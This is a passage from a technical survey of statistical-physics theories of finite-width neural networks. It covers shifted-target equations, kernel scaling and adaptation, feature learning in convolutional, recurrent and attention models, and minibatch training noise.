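For the two-weight model with N hidden neurons, the generating function has a closed form at x = 1, 𝒞(t) = −(N/2)·ln(1 − Kt²/N), and a single training example gives the equation

y = σ²e + Ke/(1 − Ke²/N).

The last term is the predicted output. Solving for e and comparing the result with the earlier methods gives:

| Average output at x = 1 | N = 1, y = 1 | N = 1, y = 2 | N = 100, y = 20 |
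|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.44 | 0.89 | 8.89 |
| First-order correction | 0.42 | 2.67 | 33.2 |
| Shifted target | 0.63 | 1.56 | 15.60 |
| Exact | 0.41 | 1.42 | 15.59 |

For N = 1 and y = 1, the shifted target is less accurate than the plain Gaussian process because the linear and cubic terms nearly cancel and the method keeps only one of them. For y = 2, the shifted target is much closer to the exact value than the first-order correction is. In the last column it is almost exact, while the first-order correction predicts an output well above the label.

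A label of 20 is absurdly improbable under this prior, but a large training set can produce the same effect with ordinary labels. In the example with perpendicular inputs, 100 labels of size 1 act together like one label of size 10. (The other 99 combinations of the inputs have a label of zero. They add fluctuations, which the method ignores.)

Naveh and Ringel estimate that the saddle-point approximation is good if n·e² is much larger than 1, where e is the typical size of a scaled error. In the three columns of the table, n·e² is 3.4, 4.8 and 484. The estimate is heuristic and assumes that Δg depends on a sizeable fraction of the training set rather than on a few influential examples.

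To find the variance, they expand around the saddle point to second order. On the training inputs, the result is the covariance of a Gaussian process with kernel K + ΔK, where ΔK is the derivative of Δg with respect to the errors. For the two columns with N = 1, this gives variances of 0.170 and 0.193, compared with exact values of 0.146 and 0.214. At a test input the variance has further terms, which they evaluate by treating the fluctuations as Gaussian. In their toy models, finite width changed the variance much less than the mean.

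They give a second derivation that covers other losses. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the scaled error becomes the difference between the true and predicted class probabilities. They didn't solve the equations for that loss.

### A convolutional network with one filter to find

Their main test uses a convolutional network with one hidden layer and no activation function. In this example N is no longer the width. It is the number of windows into which the input is cut, each of length S, so the input has NS components. The windows don't overlap. The network has C channels, each with a filter w_c that it applies to every window x̃ᵢ:

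f(x) = Σ_c Σᵢ a_{i,c}·(w_c·x̃ᵢ).

The labels come from a "teacher" network of the same kind with a single filter w\*, and the inputs are Gaussian.

A general linear function of the input has NS coefficients, or 3,600 for N = S = 60, but the teacher is defined by only N + S = 120 numbers. The network's architecture suits this structure because all the windows provide evidence about the same few filters. The Gaussian process can't use this structure because its kernel ignores filter sharing, as in the CIFAR-10 networks. Here the kernel is λ·x·x′ with λ = 1/(NS), the same as for a fully connected linear network.

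Naveh and Ringel replace the sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, as in the large-dataset formula for Gaussian processes. The average error at every input is then the same fraction of the target g:

g(x) − f̄(x) = α·g(x).

All the unknown errors reduce to the number α, the fraction of the target that the network leaves unlearned. The terms in the series for Δg form a geometric series, whose sum gives

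α = (σ²/n)/(λ + σ²/n)·(1 − α_Δ),

α_Δ = (λ²/C)·(αn/σ²)³ / [1 − (λ/C)·(αn/σ²)²].

The first factor is the unlearned fraction for the Gaussian process, and α_Δ is the size of the shift relative to the target. Naveh and Ringel calculated the fourth and sixth cumulants and conjectured the pattern for the rest. One can confirm their sum with the Gaussian integral that gives 𝒞 for the two-weight model. The two equations are the same when K = λ, there are C neurons, the label is 1 and the output noise is σ²/n.

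The amount of data needed follows from the denominator of α_Δ, which reaches zero when α = σ²√(CNS)/n. With very many channels, α is close to the Gaussian process value and below this limit. As C decreases, α changes continuously and can't cross the limit, so

α < σ²√(CNS)/n.

The network therefore learns most of the target once n is several times σ²√(CNS). The Gaussian process leaves a fraction 1/(1 + n/(σ²NS)) of the target unlearned, so n must be several times σ²NS for it to learn most of the target. With N = S = 60, σ² = 1 and 8 channels, σ²√(CNS) is about 170 examples and σ²NS is 3,600.

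Solving the equation for 650 examples and a target of unit size gives:

| Channels C | Fraction unlearned α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| Infinite (Gaussian process) | 0.85 |

On this task, adding channels makes the predictions steadily worse. The first-order correction can't describe the top rows of the table, where finite width removes most of the Gaussian process's error.

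### Comparison with trained networks

The large-dataset formula is inaccurate for training sets of this size, so Naveh and Ringel multiply the learned fraction it predicts by a correction factor q. For n = 200 and N = S = 30, the formula predicts that the Gaussian process leaves 82% of the target unlearned on its own training inputs. It actually leaves about 47%, so q = 2.90. An analytical estimate of q is 2.43, about 16% too low.

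They say q can be treated as a fitting parameter, but they compute it by running ordinary Gaussian process regression on the same data, so it doesn't depend on the trained networks. The training and test inputs have different values of q. One solves the equation for α with the training value, then inserts that α on the right-hand side with the test value.

The experiments used noisy full-batch training at σ² = 1, and averaged the outputs over time and over random seeds. The step sizes were 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, with 10 and 30 seeds respectively, and gave nearly the same results. N was equal to S in all of them:

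| Filter length S | Input dimension NS | Training examples n |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 62 |
| 30 | 900 | 200 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 650 |

The number of examples, n, grows roughly as S^1.7. That is too slow for the Gaussian process, which needs n to grow as S², but more than enough for the network, whose number of weights grows only as S when the number of channels is fixed.

The measured values of α followed the predicted curves over a wide range of C, and the agreement improved as n grew, as expected for a theory of large training sets. Deviations were visible at n = 62, but the points lay close to the curve at n = 650. The paper's estimate of the error in the saddle-point approximation is about 5% of α for n = 650 and 8 channels. Runs with σ² = 0.1 and 0.01 gave qualitatively similar results.

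Another measurement shows how far these networks were from the range where a 1/C expansion works. The squared gap to the Gaussian process began to fall as 1/C² at around 32 channels for S = 15 and around 128 for S = 30. The expansion therefore needs more channels when the input dimension is larger.

### The teacher's filter in the trained weights

The improvement over the Gaussian process suggests that the network has found the teacher's filter. To look for it, one can't simply average the hidden weights, because the average is zero, as in the two-weight model. Naveh and Ringel study the covariance matrix of the filters instead, Σ_W = (S/C)·Σ_c w_c w_cᵀ, which has S rows and columns. To leading order in 1/C, its average over trained networks is approximately the identity matrix plus

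(2/C)·λ/(λ + σ²/n)²·w\*w\*ᵀ.

So on average, the training data leave a trace of the teacher's filter at any finite number of channels, but random variation may hide it in a single network. With random filters, the eigenvalues of Σ_W follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which spreads them over an interval whose upper edge is (1 + √(S/C))². The extra term produces a separate eigenvalue above this interval only if its strength exceeds about √(S/C).

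For S = 60, n = 650 and σ² = 1, the strength is 168/C. Setting this equal to √(60/C) gives a critical number of about 473 channels. With fewer channels, one eigenvalue should stand apart from the rest, and its eigenvector should point partly along w\*. With more, the spectrum should look like that of random filters. Naveh and Ringel call these the feature-learning and lazy-learning regimes, and expect the transition to become sharp as n and S grow.

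The eigenvalues of the trained networks behaved this way, with an outlier when there were few channels and a histogram indistinguishable from the Marchenko–Pastur curve when there were many. At S = 60 the upper edge of the measured spectrum was blurred, so the researchers instead located the transition using Q = w\*ᵀΣ_W w\*, which measures how much the filters vary along the teacher's direction. Q crossed the theoretical upper edge very close to 473 channels.

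The match may be partly a coincidence. At 473 channels the upper edge is 1.84, but the leading-order formula gives Q = 1.36. If the measured Q reached the edge there, the teacher's filter had a stronger effect than the formula predicts. The formula also keeps only the first term in 1/C, and it is applied at widths where finite-width effects on the outputs are large. Naveh and Ringel conjecture that the statistics of the weights are much less sensitive to width than the outputs are, but they leave the proof to later work.

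### The threshold for quadratic networks

The other toy model is nonlinear. The network adds up the squares of M linear functions of the input, with a constant multiple of ‖x‖² subtracted so that its average under the prior is zero:

f(x) = Σ_m (w_m·x)² − σ_w²‖x‖².

Here σ_w²/M is the prior variance of each weight. The target has the same form but has only one squared term. Recovering w\* from the squares (w\*·x)² is called phase retrieval.

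The sum of squares can't be negative, whatever the weights, which rules out most quadratic functions. The corresponding Gaussian process, whose kernel is proportional to (x·x′)², doesn't have this restriction. It has to learn every coefficient of a general quadratic function, which takes on the order of d² examples in d dimensions. Earlier work found that, with vanishing noise, these networks need only about n = 2d examples. For d = 20, that is 40 examples, while a general quadratic function has 210 coefficients.

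All the cumulants are again available at once, because the weights appear quadratically in the exponent of the generating function:

𝒞(t) = −(M/2)·ln det[I − (2σ_w²/M)·Σ_μ t_μ x_μx_μᵀ] − σ_w²·Σ_μ t_μ‖x_μ‖².

The network has no output weights with random signs, so its odd cumulants don't vanish. They partly reflect that the outputs are bounded from below.

Naveh and Ringel solved the shifted-target equations numerically for d = 20 and M = 80, without replacing sums by averages. They lowered σ² gradually from 1 to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the solver from failing, and repeated the calculation for 60 random datasets. The median test error fell to a low value at about n = 2d. A first-order correction to the Gaussian process would be unlikely to predict this threshold, because it would have to reduce the required n from order d² to order d.

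This result shows that the equations reproduce the effect, but it is weaker evidence than the convolutional experiment because it involves no new training runs. The researchers didn't determine whether the threshold becomes a sharp jump or stays a smooth transition at large d. For σ² = 1, they derived an approximate solution by hand, in which the error falls as 1/n and good predictions require n of order Md, the number of weights in the network.

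### Where the method can be used

In both toy models, the weights enter the generating function through Gaussian integrals, so a single formula contains every cumulant. No such formula is generally available for a ReLU network or a deeper nonlinear one. One could keep only the first few cumulants, but if the higher ones matter, this has the same problem as the 1/N expansion. Even with all the cumulants, the general equations have one unknown per training example. Reducing these to a single α relies on Gaussian inputs and a target that the network reproduces up to a factor.

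Helias and colleagues group the method with theories that don't expand around the Gaussian process, most of which change the kernel instead of the target. One of these, *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021), goes beyond two-layer toy models to a three-layer fully connected network and a deeper convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10.

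## How training data change the kernel

Labels can change the kernel of a finite-width network, as they do in the two-weight model. Several theories describe such networks using the formulas of Gaussian process regression, but with a kernel that depends on the training data.

### A mixture of Gaussian processes

The prior of a network with one hidden layer is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each fixed setting of the hidden weights wᵢ. Each has its own kernel,

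K_w(x, x′) = (c_a/N)·Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′),

where c_a is again the total prior variance of the output weights. The average of K_w over random hidden weights is the NNGP kernel K.

Training data turn each of these Gaussian processes into its own posterior, by the usual regression formulas. They also reweight the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a set of hidden weights is its prior probability times the evidence, the density of the labels under its Gaussian process:

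p(y | w) ∝ det(K_w + σ²I)^(−1/2) · exp(−½·yᵀ(K_w + σ²I)⁻¹y).

The exponential gives less weight to kernels under which the labels would be implausibly large, and the determinant gives less weight to kernels that spread probability over many outputs that didn't occur. The average output of trained networks is the average of the regression prediction K_w\*(K_w + σ²I)⁻¹y over the reweighted mixture. This is exact for the Gibbs distribution, and also holds for deeper networks if one fixes every layer but the last.

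In the two-weight model, K_w at x = 1 is 0.4u². Its average depends on the label:

| Training data | Average kernel at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| y = 0 | 0.12 |
| y = 1 | 0.24 |
| y = 2 | 0.64 |

A label of zero lowers the kernel because small outputs are more probable under a small kernel. Labels of 1 and 2 raise it.

Regression with the average kernel gives outputs of 0.54 for y = 1 and 1.53 for y = 2, while the exact values are 0.41 and 1.42. They differ because the kernel of a single neuron still varies widely after training. In wide networks, the reweighted mixture is often narrow enough for one kernel to represent it, and the task is then to find that kernel.

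The more K_w varies under the prior, the wider the range of kernels that training can produce. According to *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), networks can adapt to their data because of these fluctuations.

### Kernel scaling in linear networks

For a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x), there is a shortcut. Instead of fixing the hidden weights, fix the output weights. The output is (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ)·x, and the vector in brackets is Gaussian with a variance proportional to ‖a‖², the sum of the squared output weights. The outputs therefore form a Gaussian process with kernel Q·K, where

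Q = ‖a‖²/c_a.

One number now describes every kernel in the mixture. Under the prior, NQ is a sum of N squared standard Gaussian numbers, and for large N the density of Q is close to exp(−(N/2)(Q − ln Q)) up to a constant. It peaks at Q = 1. Multiplying it by the evidence gives a posterior proportional to exp(−S(Q)), with

S(Q) = (N/2)(Q − ln Q) + ½·yᵀ(QK + σ²I)⁻¹y + ½·ln det(QK + σ²I).

Physicists call S the action. For large N, the posterior concentrates near its minimum. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 2Q/N gives the saddle-point equation

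Q = 1 + (1/N)·[eᵀQKe − tr(QK(QK + σ²I)⁻¹)], with e = (QK + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The vector e again contains the scaled training errors. Li and Sompolinsky first derived this theory in 2021. Helias and colleagues rederive it from the length of the output weights, as this section does, so Q has a direct meaning that one can check in a trained network.

The equation compares the labels with what the kernel predicts. Let qᵢ be an eigenvalue of QK and ŷᵢ the component of the labels along its eigenvector. The bracket is then the sum over i of

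qᵢ/(qᵢ + σ²) · [ŷᵢ²/(qᵢ + σ²) − 1].

The kernel grows if the squared labels exceed their predicted variance qᵢ + σ², and shrinks if they fall below it. The trace can't exceed the number of examples n, and eᵀQKe can't exceed ‖y‖²/(4σ²), which also grows like n for labels of a fixed size. If N is much larger than n, the bracket divided by N is close to zero, so Q ≈ 1 and the kernel is close to the NNGP kernel. If n and N grow in proportion, Q stays different from 1 however large the network is.

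For the previous section's example of 100 perpendicular inputs with labels of 1 or −1, the equation gives:

| Width N | Q | Average output as a share of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.44 |

Integrating over Q exactly gives the same shares to two decimals, even at N = 10. If the labels were ±0.6, where 0.6 is the standard deviation of a label under the prior, Q would be 1 at every width. Without the trace, the equation reduces to the shifted-target equation for this model, which gives a share of 0.63 at N = 100.

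For a linear network with L hidden layers of equal width, Helias and colleagues obtain the kernel Q^L·K, where Q satisfies the same kind of equation. They assume that every layer contributes the same factor, and check that this solution is more probable than ones with unequal factors.

Pacelli and colleagues extended kernel scaling to non-linear networks in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*. In Helias and colleagues' derivation for one hidden layer, the extension amounts to treating a hidden neuron's responses to different inputs as jointly Gaussian. The action then keeps its form, but K is now the NNGP kernel of the non-linear network.

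Kernel scaling has a built-in limit, because

QK\*(QK + σ²I)⁻¹y = K\*(K + (σ²/Q)I)⁻¹y.

A network whose kernel changes only in size therefore makes the same average predictions as an infinitely wide network with output noise σ²/Q. Training adjusts the effective noise level to the labels, but the network is still biased toward the same functions.

### Kernel adaptation

To let the kernel change shape, one treats the whole matrix of kernel values as unknown. Reweighting a distribution changes the average of any quantity, to leading order, by its covariance with the logarithm of the new weighting. Here the weighting is the evidence, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to the kernel entry for examples γ and δ is ½(e_γe_δ − M_γδ). The kernel C after training is therefore approximately

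C_αβ = K_αβ + ½·Σ_γδ Cov(K_αβ, K_γδ)·(e_γe_δ − M_γδ),

with M = (C + σ²I)⁻¹ and e = My. The covariances describe how the entries of K_w vary together under the prior. They shrink as 1/N and also make up the fourth cumulant in the perturbative corrections. Because C appears on both sides, one has to solve for a kernel that is consistent with the errors it leaves. Helias and colleagues reach the same equation for non-linear networks by keeping the first two cumulants of the kernel.

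The product e_γe_δ is positive if the network's errors on examples γ and δ have the same sign. Training raises a kernel entry if, under the prior, that entry tends to be large when the entries for such pairs are large. Inputs that need similar corrections therefore become more similar inside the network, which is how feature learning appears in the kernel.

For a linear hidden layer, one can keep all the cumulants, and the equation becomes

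C⁻¹ = K⁻¹ − (1/N)·(eeᵀ − M).

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel obtained this equation in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* as a special case of a theory for deeper networks. If one neglects M, it has an explicit solution:

C = K + (Ke)(Ke)ᵀ/(N − eᵀKe).

Training adds a rank-one term to the kernel along Ke and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Each entry changes only by order 1/N, but these changes add up along the labels, shifting one eigenvalue by order n/N.

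The average training outputs are Ce = Q·Ke, with Q = 1/(1 − eᵀKe/N). That is the Q of kernel scaling without the trace. For the average output of a linear network, it therefore makes no difference whether the kernel grows in one direction or in all of them, because the regression only uses the direction that matches the labels. The variance does depend on it. The example with 100 perpendicular inputs and N = 100 shows both effects:

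| Theory | Average output as a share of the label | Variance along the label vector | Variance in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Kernel scaling | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Kernel adaptation | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Exact | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Kernel scaling predicts the average output correctly but misses the extra variance along the label vector, which is caused by fluctuations of Q. Kernel adaptation predicts a variance that depends on the direction, but it overestimates the average output. The kernel matrix has 5,050 independent entries here, and 100 neurons are too few to keep them all close to their most probable values. Helias and colleagues show that the simple formula for the probability of a kernel matrix is accurate only if the number of directions in the data is much smaller than N.

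### When each description suffices

How the output layer scales with width decides how much these fluctuations matter. In standard scaling, used so far, the prior variance of each output weight is proportional to 1/N. In mean-field scaling it is proportional to 1/N², and the output noise variance is divided by N as well. For the training rule, this means a temperature and a hidden-layer weight decay that are both N times smaller, with the same decay on the last layer. The action becomes

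S(Q) = (N/2)·[Q − ln Q + yᵀ(QK + σ²I)⁻¹y] + ½·ln det(QK + σ²I).

The label term now has the same factor N as the prior, so the labels change the kernel even at infinite width. For a single example with y = 1, K = 0.16 and σ² = 0.2, Q rises to 2.16 as N goes to infinity, while in standard scaling it goes to 1. The determinant term has no factor N, so it becomes negligible as N grows with the training set fixed.

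Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *From Kernels to Features*, derive a theory that covers both scalings and the range between them. In mean-field scaling, the most probable kernel is accurate enough, while standard scaling requires corrections for kernel fluctuations. Their comparison of scaling and adaptation gives a fairly clear division of labour:

- **Average output of a linear network.** Kernel scaling suffices in both scalings, and is far simpler because it has one unknown instead of a matrix.
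- **Variance of the outputs.** In mean-field scaling, the variance adapts to the directions that matter for the task. Kernel adaptation predicts this and kernel scaling doesn't.
- **Average output of a non-linear network.** Here adaptation can change how the required number of examples grows with the size of the problem. Rescaling the NNGP kernel misses this change.

For fully connected networks in standard scaling, *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* also recommends kernel scaling as the more natural choice, although leading corrections to kernel adaptation recover much of the effect of kernel scaling.

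Rubin and colleagues checked the predicted average outputs against networks trained by Langevin dynamics. The networks were linear, in mean-field scaling, with 100 hidden neurons, 200 inputs and 80 training examples of a linearly separable task. For each training example and for 1,000 test inputs, they compared the predicted difference between label and average output with the measured difference. The adaptive theory's predictions matched the measurements, but the NNGP kernel's did not. A network with the S-shaped error function as its activation gave similar results. The networks are small, but the training set is nearly as large as the width, and a fixed kernel should fail in that regime.

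### Feature learning in deeper networks

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel extend kernel adaptation to any number of layers. Each hidden layer has one kernel for the inputs its neurons receive and another for their responses. In an infinitely wide network, a layer's kernels depend only on the layers below it, but in their equations a layer's kernel also shifts in response to the layer above. They argue that the inputs to hidden neurons stay nearly Gaussian even when the kernels change a lot, so one kernel per layer is enough to describe those inputs.

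The size of the change depends on the feature-learning scale

χ = eᵀKe/N.

In the linear formula above, Q is 1/(1 − χ), so the kernel hardly changes when χ is small. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel estimate that χ grows in proportion to the mean training error times n²/N, so it can be of order one even when 1/N is tiny. An expansion in 1/N then fails because it relies on χ being small. Their equations keep every power of χ and neglect only terms that are small in 1/N.

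Experiments tested the theory on networks with two hidden layers and 512 or 1,024 random training inputs. The labels came from a teacher network with a single neuron in each hidden layer. At large width, the fully connected networks learned features appreciably only with mean-field scaling, while the convolutional networks learned features without it. The most strongly fluctuating combination of first-layer weights, the one most likely to violate the theory's assumption, became closer to Gaussian as the problem grew.

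*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* finds that scaling down only the output layer strengthens kernel adaptation in all the hidden layers. The adaptation depends on the error signal, which travels backwards through the network, and on how strongly each layer responds to a change in its input. Adaptation is strongest slightly away from the critical weight scale, at which signals neither die out nor become chaotic as they pass through many layers.

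Adapted kernels also improve predictions on some real images. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive one kernel for Langevin training and another for noiseless training with weight decay. For networks with one hidden layer, both kernels predicted better than the NNGP kernel on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. The calculated kernels closely matched the kernels of trained finite-width networks.

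### Choosing a kernel by its improbability

Papagiannouli and colleagues reach a similar selection rule from large-deviation theory, which calculates how fast the probability of a rare event falls as a system grows. In a network of width N, the prior probability of a kernel κ other than the NNGP kernel falls like exp(−N·I(κ)), where the cost I(κ) is zero for the NNGP kernel. They multiply the loss by N as well, so that the data can outweigh this cost. The selected kernel then minimises

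I(κ) + ½·yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y,

where the I in brackets is the identity matrix. This has the form of the mean-field action without the determinant. They prove that the minimum differs from the NNGP kernel unless all the labels are zero.

The prior was checked by drawing 10 million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256 and measuring how often the output exceeded a given value. As the width increased, the decay of these frequencies approached the predicted rate.

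For the posterior, they trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on six points of a step function and measured the output at x = 5, well outside the training range. They sampled using Langevin steps with a Metropolis correction, which they found more reliable here than Langevin steps alone. With the loss multiplied by N, the outputs clustered around the value that the theory predicts, with a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187. With the ordinary loss, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation was 1.977.

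The narrow distribution is weaker evidence for kernel selection than it looks. Under the scaling used, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would also have a smaller standard deviation, reduced by a factor of √128 to 0.175. The two means differ by only a third of the narrower standard deviation, so this test hardly distinguishes a selected kernel from a fixed one. The calculated curves do show the two kernels' predictions diverging as the input moves away from the training data.

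### Neurons that specialise

Neurons can differ greatly in ways the kernel doesn't show. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* describes the distribution of a single neuron's weights. Each neuron interacts with the average output of all the others, so the neurons become independent draws from one distribution. That distribution must produce the same average output that was used to derive it.

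The test task was sparse parity, in which each input is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of a few of them. The networks had 512 ReLU neurons and were trained by Langevin dynamics on training sets of different sizes. They learned nothing about the target until the training set reached a critical size, at which point their error fell abruptly. The mean-field model predicts this critical size semi-quantitatively, whereas the NNGP kernel predicts only a slow, smooth improvement.

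After the transition, the error of the trained networks fell much faster than the model predicts. The paper attributes the gap to feedback between neurons. A neuron that happens to align with the relevant inputs receives larger gradients and aligns further. This improves the network's prediction and shrinks the error for every neuron, so weight decay outweighs the gradients in less aligned neurons. With 100 training examples, before the transition, no neuron had a strong link to the target. With 1,000 examples, a few neurons had strong links and most had almost none.

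A model that treats all neurons as typical draws from a nearly round distribution misses these few specialized neurons. Giving the hidden weights on each input their own prior variance, determined from the data, corrects this. The modified model quantitatively matched the learning curves of the trained networks across training-set sizes and noise levels, though it still assumes that the neurons are independent.

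### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same hidden weights at every time step, so unrolled in time it looks like a deep feedforward network whose layers all share their weights. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* describes both kinds of network with one kernel, which has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of time steps or layers. The equations differ only in that the feedforward network has no prior correlations between different layers, because its layers have independent weights.

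In recurrent networks trained by Langevin dynamics to produce a sine wave over ten time steps, the measured kernels approached the calculated one as the width increased, and they already matched it accurately at large but finite widths.

They then compared the recurrent and feedforward networks, each with 2,048 hidden neurons, on a classification task with four perpendicular inputs and a label only at the last step. When the labels were small relative to the outputs that the prior allows, both architectures had the same kernel, which already differed from the NNGP kernel. Above a critical label strength, the recurrent network's hidden states at different times began to point in the same direction, and one eigenvalue of its weight matrix separated from the rest. The feedforward network showed no such change.

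If some labels in a sequence are missing, the recurrent network's shared weights help it predict them. A feedforward network has independent weights for those time steps, so its predictions there fall back to the mean.

### Attention heads that copy

For each position in a text, an attention head in a language model computes a weight for every other position and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights form the attention matrix G. *Phase Transitions in Attention* studies how many training sequences a single head needs to learn to copy the previous token at each position. Each sequence consists of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V.

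The calculation follows the same steps as the one for the mixture of Gaussian processes. For a fixed attention matrix G, the output is Gaussian because the output weights are. The posterior over attention matrices is therefore proportional to the prior over G times the evidence of the targets under G. Since all positions play equivalent roles in this task, the researchers write G as a combination of uniform attention to all positions and attention to the previous position only. The action then depends on two numbers, the strengths of these two patterns.

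The result depends on how the head turns its scores into weights. Linear attention uses the scores directly, while the usual softmax attention makes the weights positive and sum to one.

| Type of attention | Change | Sequences needed, for large L |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | From ignoring the context to uniform attention | grows as V² |
| Linear | From uniform attention to copying, gradually | grows as L^1.5·V^0.5 |
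| Softmax | From uniform attention to copying, abruptly | grows as L·(ln L)² |

In linear attention, the strength of the uniform pattern rises continuously from zero once the amount of data passes a critical value, which is a second-order transition. The theory predicts this at about 23 sequences in the main example, and copying takes over gradually at around 320. In softmax attention, the action has two minima, one close to uniform attention and one close to copying. At about 300 sequences, the copying minimum becomes the lower one and the most probable pattern jumps to it, which is a first-order transition.

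Networks trained with Adam and networks sampled by Langevin dynamics both closely followed the predicted strengths. The exception was linear attention near the gradual change, where the very broad posterior made the Langevin samples deviate for a while. In softmax attention, the loss dropped at the predicted number of sequences across a range of L and V.

The predictions agree with Adam because the researchers scale down the attention weights, the output weights and the output noise together. In this limit, the posterior concentrates on the minimum of the action, and noiseless training with weight decay searches for the same minimum. The test therefore shows that Adam can find the most probable attention pattern, but not that it samples the posterior in general.

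The transition appears across separate networks trained on different amounts of data, not within one training run. For softmax attention, the researchers conclude that no measurement of a network trained on fewer than the critical number of sequences would show that copying would appear with slightly more data.

### What the calculations require

All these theories depend on averages over Gaussian numbers. For the error function, the average product of two responses has a closed form, an arcsine of the kernel, which is one reason the error function is used so often. ReLU networks require more work because their responses are never negative, so the equations of Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel must include the mean input to each layer as well as its kernel.

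The required computation grows quickly with the training set. The general equation for a non-linear network contains a covariance for every combination of four training examples, or 10¹² combinations for n = 1,000 before using symmetries. Linear networks avoid this because their covariances follow from the kernel itself. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) notes that many existing theories require computationally intensive numerical solutions of high-dimensional equations. It proposes an approximation that expands around a kernel that already includes the effects of feature learning, so the leading term suffices. In the earlier adaptive theories, the same term would give an ordinary Gaussian process without feature learning.

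Simple data make the equations easier still. The attention theory reduces a matrix to two numbers only because its tokens are random and its task treats all positions alike. It also assumes a single layer, a very large embedding dimension and output noise strong enough that averages over all inputs can replace sums over the training set. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove their results for deep networks, but their numerical experiments use one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs. For data without such structure, one has to start with the training set's kernel matrix and solve numerically for its adapted version.

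## Ordinary training and the accuracy of posterior predictions

Most networks in use aren't trained by the rule in the previous sections. Engineers train them on minibatches, often with Adam and large steps, add no noise, and stop long before the weights could reach equilibrium. The posterior mean might still be close to the outputs of networks trained this way. It might also predict the true labels well, whether or not it matches those outputs. The evidence for both claims is mixed.

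### Minibatch noise as a temperature

In 2017, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei proposed treating minibatch training with a constant step size as approximate sampling from a posterior. The random errors of the minibatch gradient take the place of the injected noise. If these errors have variance C, they add a variance of η²C to each step, while injected noise adds 2Tη. The two are equal at an effective temperature of

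T = ηC/2.

The one-weight model shows the correspondence if we train it on two contradictory examples, with x = 1 in both and labels 0 and 2. The gradient of the loss is 4(w − 1). A minibatch of one example gives either 4w or 4(w − 2), so its error is ±4 whatever the weight. C is therefore 16 and the effective temperature is 8η. At η = 0.05, training without injected noise gives about the same distribution as Langevin training at T = 0.4. The variance of the weight is 14% too large, which is the usual error from finite steps.

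This works because both examples have the same input. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the general result requires Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction and at every point, and a loss that is not flat in any direction around its minimum. Neural networks violate these conditions. For example, if a network can fit all its labels exactly, the minibatch noise vanishes at the solution and the effective temperature there is zero.

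### Currents and balanced weights

Uneven noise can also keep the weights circulating after their distribution has stopped changing, whereas the Gibbs distribution has no probability current. Take two weights with energy U = w₁²/2 + 3w₂²/2 and noise at T = 1 in each, where the two noises have a correlation of 0.5. The Fokker–Planck equation has a stationary solution in which the weights are correlated and their average motion circles the minimum once every 13 units of training time. If the noises are independent, the weights are uncorrelated and don't circulate.

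*Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) describes the general case, in which the stationary density can always be written as exp(−Φ/T) for some function Φ, but Φ is generally not the training loss. Part of the force on the weights doesn't come from Φ, and is nonzero only where a probability current flows. If this part has no sources or sinks, it points along the contours of Φ, so it carries weights between equally probable points. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes that such currents can persist after the training loss has levelled off. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't indicate that ordinary training has reached a Gibbs distribution.

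The two-weight model shows another difference. Multiplying u by a number and dividing v by it leaves the output unchanged. Let g be the slope of the minibatch loss with respect to the output at x = 1. Without weight decay, one gradient step turns u into u − ηgv and v into v − ηgu, so

u² − v² becomes (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²).

With the contradictory labels 0 and 2, g stays near ±4 even after the output has settled around 1. At η = 0.01, this shrinks the difference between u² and v² by 0.16% per step, or by a factor of e in about 600 steps. Minibatch training therefore moves the weights towards |u| = |v|, while injected noise spreads them along the valley uv = 1 until weight decay stops the spread.

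Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that minibatch noise favours balanced solutions of this kind whenever the loss has such a rescaling symmetry, as it does for every hidden neuron in a ReLU network. They also derive the stationary distribution for diagonal linear networks and find phase transitions and broken ergodicity, which one would not expect from simple diffusion.

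Naveh and colleagues argue that these differences matter little if the steps are small and the batches large. The average gradient then dominates, so both kinds of training start along nearly the same path. Later, both explore connected regions of low loss and differ mainly in which regions count as wide. The argument is heuristic and doesn't cover the large steps of ordinary training. Naveh and colleagues acknowledge that moderate learning rates consistently give better results than very small ones, even when noise is negligible, and that their theory leaves this effect out.

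### How often training finds each function

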